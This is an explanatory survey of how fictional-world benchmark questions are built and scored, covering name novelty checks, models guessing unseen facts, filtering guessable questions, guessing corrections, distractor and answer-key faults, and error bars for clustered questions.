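If a model's training data are public, researchers can search them directly. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, did this for Pythia, a 2023 family of models trained only on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They needed names that Pythia had never encountered, so they had a newer model, Gemma 4, replace real names with invented ones of a similar background. For the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, for example, it had to invent Australian-sounding names.

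They worked with eight kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or where a company has its headquarters. For each kind, they took 500 real and 500 invented names and counted how often each name occurs in the Pile. Across the eight kinds, the median count ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real names and from 0 to 2 for invented ones.

The gap is large enough to show that the method generally works, but a median of 2 means that at least half of the invented names in that group occur twice or more. This is to be expected of realistic names, especially for people, because if a name sounds right for an Australian, some Australian probably has it. A nonsense name is less likely to be taken but easier to recognise as invented.

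Srinivas and colleagues checked only a sample because they had several invented names for every real one. Even if none of 500 sampled names turned up, the share of names that do occur could still be as high as about 0.6%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

Counting how often a name appears also includes namesakes, who may be unrelated to the invented person, and misses other spellings and translations. Above all, it tests only whether the names are new. If a fictional world retold the Titanic's story with the ship renamed "Oravelle", a search for that name would find nothing, however many accounts of the Titanic the Pile contains.

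### Asking the model

When the training data are closed, the next best way to check whether a name is new is to test the model itself. Asking the model whether it recognises the name isn't very reliable. Srinivas and colleagues found that Pythia strongly tends to complete a sentence with specific details, such as a named birthplace, whether or not the person is in its training data. A made-up birthplace can therefore look like evidence that the model recognised the name.

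A model's internal activity is more informative. Srinivas and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell real names from invented ones using the numbers Pythia computes while processing each name. In models with over two billion parameters, the classifier scored a real name higher than an invented one more than 90% of the time. It did worst on people and places, where the invented names occurred most often in the Pile. The method requires access to the model's internals. Also, because Gemma generated all the invented names, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise patterns typical of Gemma's output.

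A related test measures how strongly a model classes an entity as real. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) gave models unfinished statements such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word, averaging the results over several wordings. They tested real entities (penicillin), well-known fictional ones (the Millennium Falcon) and made-up ones (Orrenhaus Labs). They wanted to see how training on invented documents blurs these distinctions, but the maker of a fictional world could use the same test to vet names.

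Before any such training, Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, rated real entities 87 percentage points higher on average than made-up ones, so the made-up ones can't have averaged more than 13%. But it gave 25% to the made-up entities that the training documents would later describe. Llama-3.3-70B gave those same entities 38.5% and the other made-up ones at most 22%. Llama had seen neither group, so some invented names evidently sound more real than others.

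The percentages depend heavily on the measurement method. When Nutter and colleagues estimated the same beliefs from Qwen's internal activity, made-up entities averaged 45% and real ones 76%. Someone building a question set should therefore compare names under a single method rather than rely on a fixed threshold.

A low score also doesn't show whether a name is new. Qwen gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, although few names are likely to be more common in its training data. The score has to be measured before any fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change it. After Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen directly on documents about unrelated topics, it gave Harry Potter a 55% chance.

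Another option is to test whether changing the names changes the model's answer. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace the names in a question and its documents with three different sets of invented names, have the model answer each version, and translate the answers back into the original names. They accept the model's answer to the original question if at least two of the three translated answers agree with it. Otherwise, the model abstains.

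They use this procedure to detect answers that don't rest on the documents, but it could also expose a troublesome name. If a model's answer changes when only an invented name changes, the name is probably influencing the answer. This test works even if nobody knows where the model encountered the name. Nguyen and colleagues choose replacements said to have no attested referents in standard English, but one of their examples, the place name "Nova", is also the name of a village in Ohio. The procedure cannot detect a retold event, because renaming the Oravelle, for example, doesn't change the fact that it strikes an iceberg.

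### Why nobody can prove absence

To prove that a name is absent from a model's training data, someone has to search all of that data, which most developers do not publish. Wikipedia and web searches cover only part of what it may contain, because a developer may also have used licensed books, pages that have since disappeared, users' conversations or text written by other models.

In the Pile's small validation set, the median count of real names was only between 0 and 2, the same range as for invented names in the much larger training set. Someone who searched only the validation set would therefore often have mistaken a real company for an invented one.

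Asking the model doesn't establish that a fictional world is new to it, because a model may fail to recall something it saw once or twice in training. Even with complete access to the training data, a search can miss text that has the same content in different words, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with test questions.

Dates provide a firmer argument. If a model's weights were final before anyone wrote the fictional documents, its training data can't have included them. The relevant date is when training ended, not the announced cutoff. The training data could still, by coincidence, include a real person with the same name and job as a character, or a real event that matches a fictional one.

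Choosing invented details at random limits lucky guesses to a rate that can be calculated. If a program picks the discoverer of an invented planet at random from a list of a thousand names, a model without the documents has one chance in a thousand of naming the right one. The calculation fails if a language model makes the choice, because another model may well tend to produce the same names.

For the same reason, "provably contamination-free" is too strong a description of the physics in *ORDER*. GPT-4.1 helped write the rules, so even without being given them, it might have ordered the objects in a similar way. Its score of 0.441 is good evidence that it did not, but one model's low score does not prove the same for other models.

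## Can a model answer without seeing the invented facts?

If a question is multiple-choice, a model can often pick the correct answer without having read about the invented concept being tested.

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how well 13 models from four families (GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3) answer questions about invented facts they haven't seen. They prompted each model to write hard multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects, from physics to religion, treating the concepts as real. The model also marked one of the four options as correct. For example, GPT-4o asked which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the Zorban faith. The options were the Convergence of the Five Stars, the Dance of the Solar Serpents, the Eclipse of the Twin Moons and the Rising of the Blue Comet.

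Each of the 13 models wrote 40 questions in each of 17 subjects, for a total of 8,840. Half of the questions were standalone. For the other half, the model first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept and then a question that the paragraph answers. All 13 models then answered the questions in new sessions, where they were given the question and the shuffled options without the paragraph.

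Random guessing would score 25%. The models averaged 54% on the standalone questions and 86% on the questions written from a paragraph, and one pairing of author and answerer reached 96%. The 86% is more worrying because makers of fictional worlds usually write their questions from a document too.

These percentages leave out the questions a model refused to answer, for example because the concept seemed fictional. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the standalone questions. Counting refusals as errors would lower the averages to roughly 48% and 84%, still far above chance.

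### Why the guesses are so good

Memory is an unlikely explanation. In the journal version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that Google searches returned nothing relevant for over 90% of the invented concepts. They therefore looked for clues in the questions themselves, and compared the models' results with those of several simple ways of choosing an answer.

| Way of choosing | Standalone questions | Questions written from a paragraph |
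|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 25% |
| The longest option | Slightly above 25% | Over 50% for most authors |
| The option with the lowest perplexity | 32–34% | 49–56% |
| Three researchers guessing | 35% | 55% |
| The 13 models | 54% | 86% |

The correct answer tends to be longer than the false ones when the author has written a paragraph first, perhaps because it needs more qualifications. But a model that always chose the longest option would score far below 86%.

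Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For an option of n tokens, it is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the question and the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. If the models only preferred the option that sounds most natural after the question, choosing the option with the lowest perplexity should reproduce their scores. Zhou and colleagues tried this with the four open models whose probabilities they could get, and the resulting scores were far from the models' own. They suspect that the models also compare the options with one another.

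The order of the options can't explain the scores either, because Zhou and colleagues shuffled them. Restoring the original order raised accuracy by about 3 points on the standalone questions and 1 point on the others, and by as much as 10 points for some models answering their own questions. Question writers therefore do tend to put the correct answer in certain positions, but the scores with shuffled options don't include that advantage.

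The human guessers, three AI researchers from the team, answered 340 of the questions. They found some clues that a careful test-taker would use. One question was about a company with a high rate of "Flibulation", and only the correct option mentioned Flibulation. Another asked what reduces the strength of correlations in entangled quantum systems, so only the options ending in "decay" and "dampening" were plausible. Still, the researchers struggled with most of the questions. Specialists in accounting or religion might have done better, since an invented concept often resembles a real one in the same field.

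Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of these factors is enough to explain the scores, but they tested each one alone. A model that combines length, natural wording and shared terms should score higher than any single rule, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would score.

Zhou and colleagues also found that when a model wrote five questions in a row, the other models guessed better on the later ones, and that longer questions were easier to guess than shorter ones. They take this as a sign that models drift towards the same ideas as they write, which would explain why a preceding paragraph makes such a difference. The evidence on length is only a correlation, though, and longer questions also have more room for clues.

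Older models could not answer without seeing the invented facts. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model from 2022, scored 26% on the standalone questions and 29% on the others. Mistral 7B, which has about a third as many parameters, scored 48% and 82% even without training to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference comes from the pretraining data, which overlap heavily among newer models and may include text that other models wrote. But GPT-NeoX may simply have been bad at choosing an answer by its letter, in which case it would have done no better on questions about real facts.

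### Stories and newer models

Most fictional worlds consist of events rather than textbook concepts. Zhou and colleagues also had the models write questions about stories, either imagined or written out in three to five paragraphs. In one question, the choices for the message Sarah found hidden in an antique locket were map coordinates, an old photograph, a secret code (the correct answer) and a heartfelt apology note. The models answered 54% of the questions correctly for imagined stories and 58% for written ones.

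Writing the text first made much less difference here than it did for concepts. A plausible reason is that a model can infer parts of a definition from the other parts, but has little to go on when guessing a detail such as what a locket contains. For a set of invented news stories, a blind score in the fifties therefore seems a better guess than 86%.

The newest model in the experiment is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2025 or 2026. Zhou and colleagues list Qwen, Gemini and reasoning models as untested. Newer models could be better at spotting clues, which would raise their scores, but they could also recognize fiction more often and therefore answer fewer questions.

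Indirect evidence suggests that models still make up similar things. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines cases where models writing code in the programming language Rust refer to parts of software packages that don't exist. More than one model had made up the same module in 55% of cases, compared with 25% for other invented elements. This is consistent with the finding that models from different companies kept comparing time to a river. But producing the same invention as another model is a different task from picking that model's answer out of four, so the experiment would still need to be repeated.

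### Which questions resist guessing

In NEOQA's blind test, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. Glockner and colleagues gave the model 250 multi-hop questions and 250 time-span questions, which ask how much time passed between two events. They supplied no articles, reduced the options to four and removed the option to deflect. The model got 53.6% of the multi-hop questions right and 24.4% of the time-span questions. Random guessing on 250 questions would usually score within about 5 points of 25%, so the model did no better than chance on the time-span questions but far better than chance on the multi-hop questions.

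Glockner and colleagues read the multi-hop questions that GPT-4 Turbo had guessed correctly and found no obvious giveaways. They hypothesize that GPT-4 Turbo benefits because GPT-4o wrote the entire set, and text that GPT-4o was likely to write is also probable under a similar model. Zhou and colleagues' results partly support this, because models did best on standalone questions written by themselves or by others in their family. But choosing the most probable option explained only some of the models' success in that study, and it may well explain only some of GPT-4 Turbo's.

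One of the multi-hop questions asks what the writer of an investigative piece questioned about a food company's ethical certification programme. The answer is whether the programme would be robust enough to address systemic issues, which a model might guess because one would expect a critical blogger to ask it. Another question, which is harder to guess, asks how many days passed between the announcement of a public forum and the forum itself. A model needs both dates to work this out, but neither is in the question, and knowing only one leaves all four options open. The options don't help either, because they are all numbers and nine days sounds no more likely than twelve.

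A model may still be able to guess computed answers without seeing the facts. If GPT-4o tended to have the forums it invented announced exactly one week ahead, a model that always chose seven days would beat chance. Having a program choose the dates at random would prevent this. A more serious drawback is that a wrong answer may now be due to bad arithmetic. Even with all the articles in the prompt, Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, got 79.8% of the multi-hop questions right but only 21.0% of the time-span questions.

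Removing the answer options also makes the questions harder to guess. On Gu and colleagues' open-ended questions, where the answer is a renamed person or place, models without the documents scored close to zero.

Models can still guess the answers to some open-ended questions. Zhou and colleagues had four GPT models answer the made-up questions without seeing any options, then had GPT-4o compare the answers with the original four options. The scores were still well above zero, and higher for questions written from a paragraph. Answers that matched one of the wrong options earned half marks, so the scores partly reflect models' tendency to produce the same answers, right or wrong. Even without options, a model can make a sensible guess about what causes an invented phenomenon, but not about who discovered it.

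### Filtering out the guessable questions

Most makers want to ask about more than names and time spans, so they test their questions on a model and discard those it can guess. With a paired filter, they test each question with and without the document, and keep it only if the model fails without the document and succeeds with it. Failure without the document suggests that the model neither knew the answer nor could guess it, while success with it suggests that the document contains the answer and that the grader recognises it.

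Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran both tests, but they filtered 7,500 questions down to 3,036 using only the blind result and the removal of exact duplicates. Some of the remaining questions fail the informed test. Training on the fictional documents taught Llama-3.1-8B to answer 540 questions it had previously got wrong. GPT-4o had failed 43 of those 540 even when given the source document.

Their blind test has a larger weakness. The prompt showed GPT-4o no answer options and told it to reply "UNKNOWN_ANSWER" if it didn't know. A cautious model will decline many questions it could have guessed, and the filter will keep them. For example, hardly any model would come up with Thomas Bright unaided when asked who discovered the Waterfall Whisper phenomenon. But in the multiple-choice version, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues made afterwards, he is the only person among the options, so a model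 could guess him.

Models scored above chance even before any training on the fictional documents. Llama-3.1-8B chose the correct option for 954 of the 3,036 questions, or 31.4%. That is only modestly above the 25% expected by chance, but with so many questions the difference is too large to be luck. With ten options, where chance is 10%, the weakest model tested began at around 15%.

Zhou and colleagues' data suggest that letting a model decline to answer can hide much more than this. In a separate test, they added a fifth option saying that the question has no answer because the concept doesn't exist. On average, the models chose it for 59% of the standalone questions and 28% of the others. A filter with this option would have passed those questions as unguessable, even though the same models scored 54% on the standalone questions and 86% on the others when they had only the original four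 options.

In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark team (September 2026) avoids this problem. Its filter, the gap check, selects training data rather than test questions, but a test maker could use it in the same way. A model called Qwen3.8-2.4T answers each question once with the document and once without. In the second case, the prompt tells it to answer from memory as best it can. A judge model then marks both answers against a list of at least seven criteria. If p₊ is the share of criteria met with the document and p₋ the share met without it, a question is accepted only if

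- p₊ ≥ 0.60, so the document is enough to answer it;
- p₋ ≤ 0.30, so the model can't answer it well from memory or by guessing;
- p₊ − p₋ ≥ 0.40, so the document makes a substantial difference.

The condition on the gap excludes some borderline questions. A question with p₊ = 0.65 and p₋ = 0.30 meets the other two conditions, but the document adds too little. The team doesn't require p₋ to be zero because some criteria concern format or tone, and an answer can meet those without the document.

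In the first round, 32.5% of the samples failed. A model then wrote a new question about the same document for each one, taking into account why the old question had failed. If the new question also failed, the team discarded it.

The AllSpark team's documents are real ones with altered names and numbers, so the check has to detect answers recalled from memory as well as guesses. One question asked for details such as the author and date of RFC 6979, an internet standard published in 2013. Without the documents, the model met all the content criteria on that question, but 17% of them on a question about a rewritten standard. Because the questions were different, this comparison is an illustration and not a measurement of how much memory helps.

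To see whether the check was worthwhile, the team trained one model on 3,000 samples that had passed it and another on 3,000 unfiltered samples. The first scored 19.2% on CL-bench and the second 17.8%. CL-bench has 1,899 tasks, so a difference of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that the filtered questions make better training material, not that they are impossible to guess.

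Thresholds like these need a score with several possible values, but a single attempt at a multiple-choice question is either right or wrong. One blind attempt is therefore a poor filter. A model choosing at random gets a quarter of the good questions right, so the filter discards them. The filter also has an even chance of keeping a question that the model would guess correctly half the time.

Repeating the attempt works better. Suppose the model tries each question four times, and the filter keeps the question if at most one answer is right. If the attempts are independent, a question with a 25% chance of a correct guess has a 74% chance of being kept, and one with an 80% chance of a correct guess has only a 3% chance. But a model tends to repeat its earlier choice, so it makes sense to shuffle the options between attempts and to use several models. A 2026 version of Kirchenbauer and colleagues'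 set includes each question's average grades from four blind and four informed attempts. GPT-5 mini wrote the distractors for this version with access to the source document.

No filter's results can serve as the blind score of the finished set. If the filter removes every question that one model guessed correctly, that model necessarily scores zero on the rest, while another model may guess many of them. The filter can also push later scores below chance, because it tends to keep questions whose most natural-looking option is wrong. The tester therefore has to rerun the blind test on the finished set with the model under test.

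### Correcting the score for guessing

With a fresh blind score, one can estimate how much of the informed score is due to guessing. Let a be the informed accuracy, b the blind accuracy and s the share of questions whose answers the model learned from the document. The model gets all of the learned questions right, and it guesses the rest correctly at the rate b, so

a = s + (1 − s)b, which gives s = (a − b)/(1 − b).

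s is the proportion by which the documents reduce the model's error rate. Suppose a model scores 53.6% without the documents, as GPT-4 Turbo does on the multi-hop questions, and 90% with them. Its error rate falls from 46.4% to 10%, so s = 0.364/0.464 = 0.78.

The traditional version of this correction, familiar from school exams, sets b to the chance rate. With b = 0.25, s is 0.87, which overstates what the model learned. The overstatement grows with the blind score. If b were 0.86, as on Zhou and colleagues' questions written from a paragraph, an informed score of 90% would mean a learned share of only 0.29, but the traditional version would still give 0.87.

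Both scores must come from the same model answering the same questions with the same options, and it must answer every time. The example therefore uses an invented figure of 90% instead of a result from Glockner and colleagues. When they gave GPT-4 Turbo the articles, it got 88% of the multi-hop questions right, but it had seven options, one of which was to deflect.

The formula also assumes that a model never gets a learned question wrong. If 6% of the answer keys were faulty, a model that had learned everything would score about 94%. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with 0.94 raises the estimate from 0.78 to 0.90, so faulty keys can matter as much as the choice of b.

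The estimate stays correct even if some questions are easier to guess than others, as long as the model is equally likely to learn the easy and the hard ones. The formula underestimates the share of facts learned if the model mainly learns those it could have guessed anyway, because learning them removes few errors, and overestimates it if the model mainly learns the surprising ones.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. A blind score of 53.6% on 250 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, which by itself puts s anywhere between 0.75 and 0.81.

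The assumption most likely to fail in a fine-tuning test is that training doesn't improve the model's guessing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' held-out events provide a check, because the model never saw the documents about them. Llama-3.1-8B still improved from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about these events. The formula turns this improvement into a learned share of 0.19, compared with 0.20 for the events the model did train on.

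## Which faults in the questions and the scoring distort results?

A fictional-world question set may have bad answer options or a wrong answer key even when every fact in it is new, and the scoring may reject good answers or accept poor ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues analysed such faults in their own set in detail. Even the largest models they trained levelled off at about 50% on its four-option questions, probably in part because of the answer options.

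### Options that are too different or too similar

Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose each question's distractors from the answers to other questions. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, compare each correct answer with all the others, over nine million pairs in all, and judge whether the two roughly matched in parts of speech and grammatical form. They used the best matches as distractors.

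The prompt didn't ask whether an alternative made sense as an answer, or whether it was wrong. As a result, "Western and Eastern" is an option in 965 questions (32%). One question asks who left instructions for building a steeple, and the options are William Linton, "Western and Eastern", "The Source" and "Raising the Brow: The Brow Society's Legacy". Only Linton is a person, so a reader who knows nothing about the steeple can still pick him.

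Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a question normally has one or two distractors that most people could easily eliminate. Eliminating one raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%, and eliminating two raises it to 50%.

Other distractors are too similar to the correct answer. One question asks what a diary became a symbol of. The correct answer is "shared suffering", but "shared suffering and humanity" is also an option and counts as wrong. Suppose a share d of the questions has one such near-duplicate. A model that has learned every fact but picks between the two at random would score 1 − d/2 on average. If 30% of the questions had near-duplicates, it would score about 85%.

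Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that near-duplicates of the correct answer may explain the plateau near 50%. They can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect learner would score as low as 50% only if every question had one. A model that had learned nothing would also score 50% if it could always rule out two bad options. A model that knows many of the facts but loses points to near-duplicates could score the same. A tester can tell these two models apart by asking the multiple-choice questions with the source document in the prompt. If a strong model still scores well below 100%, the options or the answer key are probably at fault.

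The stray options can also lower a score. In these experiments, a program used Llama-3.1-8B to calculate how probable each option was as a continuation of the question, without showing the model the options side by side. The most probable option counted as the model's choice. Before training, the model gave "tie" a higher probability than Thomas Bright as the discoverer of the Waterfall Whisper phenomenon. Training turned 540 wrong answers into right ones, and 147 of those wrong answers had been "Western and Eastern". The model may have learned the facts behind those 147 questions, or only that "Western and Eastern" is an unlikely answer.

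Different questions can also share an answer, as the two about Lake Ypsilon do. A model that links the event's vocabulary with the lake gets both right, even if it confuses the pilot test with the moat. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, reused the original 7,500 questions and found 6,541 answerable from their source document. These covered only 2,756 distinct facts, an average of 2.4 questions per fact. They still counted the two Lake Ypsilon questions separately, because the facts differ. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues removed repeated answers as a check, their statistics hardly changed. Repetition therefore seems to affect the precision of the average score more than the average itself.

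GPT-5 mini wrote new distractors for the 2026 version of the set instead of choosing them from existing answers. Its prompt included the fact sheet and the source document, so it could identify the kind of answer each question called for and check that a distractor wasn't also true. All the multiple-choice results in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' paper still come from the older options.

The new method can produce wrong options that a model can recognise without reading the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors to bring the number of options to ten, it was right 41% of the time, where chance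 is 10%. Model-written distractors evidently differ from correct answers in ways that another model can learn. The later version of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' set may well have the same problem, because GPT-4o wrote the correct answers and GPT-5 mini the wrong ones. The older distractors should be less prone to it, since each was the correct answer to some other question.

### Questions the evidence doesn't settle

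A question may also depend on details missing from its source. In NEOQA, GPT-4o wrote each answerable question from a few selected sentences, usually two, but its prompt also contained the whole history of the timeline, and it sometimes used details from elsewhere in that history. Glockner and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o answer its own questions from the selected sentences alone. It failed on 926 of 2,639, judging the evidence insufficient in 91% of these failures and choosing a distractor in the rest.

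Glockner and colleagues removed another 196 questions for the opposite reason, that they could be answered without reading an article. Some sentences gave vague dates such as "early June", so the researchers had GPT-4o state its assumptions in the question, and some of these assumptions gave the answer away. One question assumes that a six-month data collection begins on 1 March 2027 and that a round of field tests starts on 1 October, then asks how much time passes between the end of the data collection and the start of the tests. The assumed dates are enough to work out that the answer is one month. Together, the two filters removed 1,122 questions, or 42.5%.

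GPT-4o both writes and checks the questions, so a faulty question stays in if the model makes the same mistake both times. The filter also removes sound questions that are too hard for GPT-4o, which makes the set easier for GPT-4o and probably for similar models.

Glockner and colleagues then had three people answer each of 350 sampled questions. The majority agreed with the answer key 94% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa, a measure of how far the annotators agreed with one another, was only 0.516. Its formula is

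κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer, and Pₑ is the share expected if everyone had answered at random in the same overall proportions. Complete agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so 0.516 means that the annotators achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If Pₑ was 0.5, for example, two annotators gave the same answer about 76% of the time.

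The two results are compatible because a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose there are two possible answers and each annotator independently picks the right one with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.76 if p is 0.86. A majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.95. The majority would therefore be wrong about 5% of the time, which could account for nearly all of the 6% disagreement with the key. A large share of wrong keys is unlikely, but this check can't distinguish a small share from none.

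Agreement with the answer key was 100% on the multi-hop questions, where kappa was 0.71. It was lowest, at 87%, on questions with an added detail that no article confirms, where kappa was 0.39. Part of that low kappa may come from the formula, because the right response to these questions is always that they are unanswerable. When nearly everyone gives the same response, the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is high, so even a few disagreements reduce kappa sharply.

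The annotators also had an easier task than the models. They read two articles or two sentences, chose from two or three options, and saw a model-written argument for each option. These arguments helped them find the relevant passage, but may also have persuaded them.

### Documents that contradict each other

GPT-4o wrote the 15 documents about each of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' fictional events in separate requests, so two documents can give different answers to the same question. If a news article and a blog post disagree about a date, a question written from the article still passes the informed test, because that test uses only the article. A model trained on both may learn the blog post's date and be marked wrong for giving it.

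*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models contradict themselves. Many models wrote stories from 2,000 prompts, and OpenAI's o4-mini checked the stories for contradictions. It found 0.71 per 10,000 words in GPT-4o's stories, mostly in timelines and plot logic, and 0.11 in those of GPT-5 with reasoning. At GPT-4o's rate, the whole set of 100 events, with 15 documents of about 500 words for each event, would contain about 50 contradictions.

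That is a rough guess and may be too low. A storyteller can look back at its earlier pages, but GPT-4o wrote each document without seeing the others. The checker also misses some errors. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) points out that finding a contradiction in a story often takes common sense and general knowledge, not just comparing explicit statements. The shared fact sheet clearly helped, though. For 1,900 of the 2,756 facts, Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the expected answer from at least one document in each of the five styles.

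Worlds generated by a program largely avoid such contradictions, and the program can also rule out ambiguous questions. In *Training a Knowledge Base* (2026), some questions describe a member of an invented population and ask for the person's name, and the program ensures that only one person fits the description.

### What each answer format gets wrong

The same answer can earn different marks under different scoring methods. Chandak and colleagues tested several methods on hard mathematics problems, where a program can reliably check free-form answers. They used Scott's π, the two-rater version of Fleiss's kappa, to measure how well each method's marks matched the program's.

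| Scoring method | Error it invites | Agreement with the true marks (π) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Credits answers that the model could recognise but not produce | 0.26 |
| Most probable option | Favours familiar wording | 0.07 |
| Exact match or word overlap | Rejects correct paraphrases, or gives wrong answers partial credit | Not compared |
| Model as judge, without the correct answer | Accepts plausible wrong answers | 0.72 |
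| Model as judge, with the correct answer | Repeats any error in the answer key | 0.98 |
| Rubric | May fail a good answer over one misjudged criterion | Not compared |

The method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used for their multiple-choice scores has the lowest agreement. It may do better on invented facts than on mathematics, where a model usually has to work through several steps before answering. But it is sensitive to wording. For example, multiplying the probabilities of the words always favours "shared suffering" over "shared suffering and humanity", because each added word multiplies the total by a number below one. Taking the average per word can favour the longer phrase if the extra words are easy to predict.

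Exact matching has the opposite weakness to multiple choice, because it can mark correct answers wrong. If the answer key is "Lake Ypsilon", it rejects "by the shore of Lake Ypsilon". The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words but doesn't account for their meaning, so "Not Lake Ypsilon" scores 0.8 and "Lake Garda" scores 0.5.

A model acting as judge can recognise paraphrases, but in a fictional world it needs the correct answer or the document. Without either, it can't check where the first pilot test took place, for example, and can only judge whether an answer sounds plausible. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that withholding the official answer from judges made their marks much less reliable and raised the scores. When given the correct answer, even a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a π of 0.97 in Chandak and colleagues' test. They didn't check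 whether the judge would accept a vague answer or a list of several.

A judge also can't fix a vague question. When Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from MMLU-Pro and a set of hard science questions called GPQA, they had to drop more than half of the questions, many of which were too vague without the options. "What did the diary become a symbol of?" is also too vague, since a model could reasonably answer "resilience". Glockner and colleagues chose multiple choice for NEOQA partly for this reason and partly to avoid paying for a judge.

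Longer tasks usually need a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. CL-bench, by Dou and colleagues, has an average of 16.6 criteria per task. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a related test about everyday situations, averages 13.2 and counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a task with 13 criteria passes 88% of the time (0.99¹³).

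An all-or-nothing rule also magnifies faults in the rubric. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements in CL-bench to their sources and found 70, or 0.4%, that nobody could derive from the material provided. If each belonged to a different task, 3.7% of the 1,899 tasks would be solvable only by luck under this rule.

Scoring an answer by the share of criteria it meets is more lenient, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that criteria often depend on one another. An answer may then earn credit for a conclusion that rests on a wrong step.

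### Why the number of events limits precision

A model's results on questions about the same event tend to be correlated, because the questions may share a confusing document, an unusual name or an easy plot. A score on 3,000 questions can therefore be less precise than the number of questions suggests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of a model's score was 0.44 when calculated as though the questions were independent, and 1.34 when the calculation accounted for the shared passages.

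The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect gives a quick estimate of the loss. If there are m questions per event and r is the correlation between the results of two questions about the same event, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

If a test has 100 events with 30 questions each, and the correlation r between results on questions about the same event is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 3,000 questions then give only as precise an estimate as about 770 independent ones. For a model that scores 45%, the 95% margin of error grows from 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points.

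The result depends heavily on r. If r is 0.3, the design effect is 9.7, the set is as informative as about 310 independent questions, and the margin is 5.5 points. Miller's figures suggest this range is realistic. The figures would imply an r of about 0.54 for DROP and about 0.09 for RACE-H, a reading test for secondary schools, if every passage had the same number of questions.

Writing more questions about the same events soon adds little. With r at 0.1, writing 60 questions instead of 30 about each of 100 events would raise the effective number of questions from 770 to about 870, and further questions about those events could never raise it above 1,000. Inventing another 100 events with 30 questions each would double the effective number from 770 to about 1,540.

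Testers don't have to guess r, because they can measure from the data how much results vary between events. The software tool *evalci* (2026) draws whole groups of questions at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the score for each draw, and uses the spread of those scores as the margin of error. Without such a correction, a small gap between two sets of events can look meaningful even if it is due to chance. If r is 0.1, the standard error of the difference between scores on Kirchenbauer and colleagues' training and held-out events is nearly 4 points.

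Questions that share material should be in the same group. In NEOQA, the events in a timeline share characters, so grouping by timeline is safer than grouping by event. The main test has 1,157 answerable questions but only 12 timelines. If the correlation within a timeline (r) were 0.1, those questions would provide about as much information as 110 independent ones.

With so few groups, even the corrected margin of error tends to be too small. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that directly estimates the variation between groups. In the paper's simulations, this model gave more reliable intervals than the standard methods.

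A comparison of two models is more precise when both answer the same questions, because events that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. If each score has a standard error of 1.8 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the two scores also has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the models had answered questions about different events, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points.

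## What is measured when the documents are in the prompt?

When the fictional documents are in the prompt, a question can require a model to find a sentence, combine several sentences, apply a new rule, or recognise that evidence is missing. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

The document about the Ring of Silence Protocol states that engineers held the first pilot test at Lake Ypsilon, so a model only needs to find that sentence to name the place. If a second document gives the lake's province, a question about the province where the test took place requires both documents. Suppose the protocol also banned boat engines after dark within two kilometres of the shore. A tester could then ask whether a fishing boat one kilometre from shore may start its motor at midnight. No document mentions that boat, so the model has to apply the rule. If no document identifies who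 paid for the test, the model should decline to answer a question about the funding.

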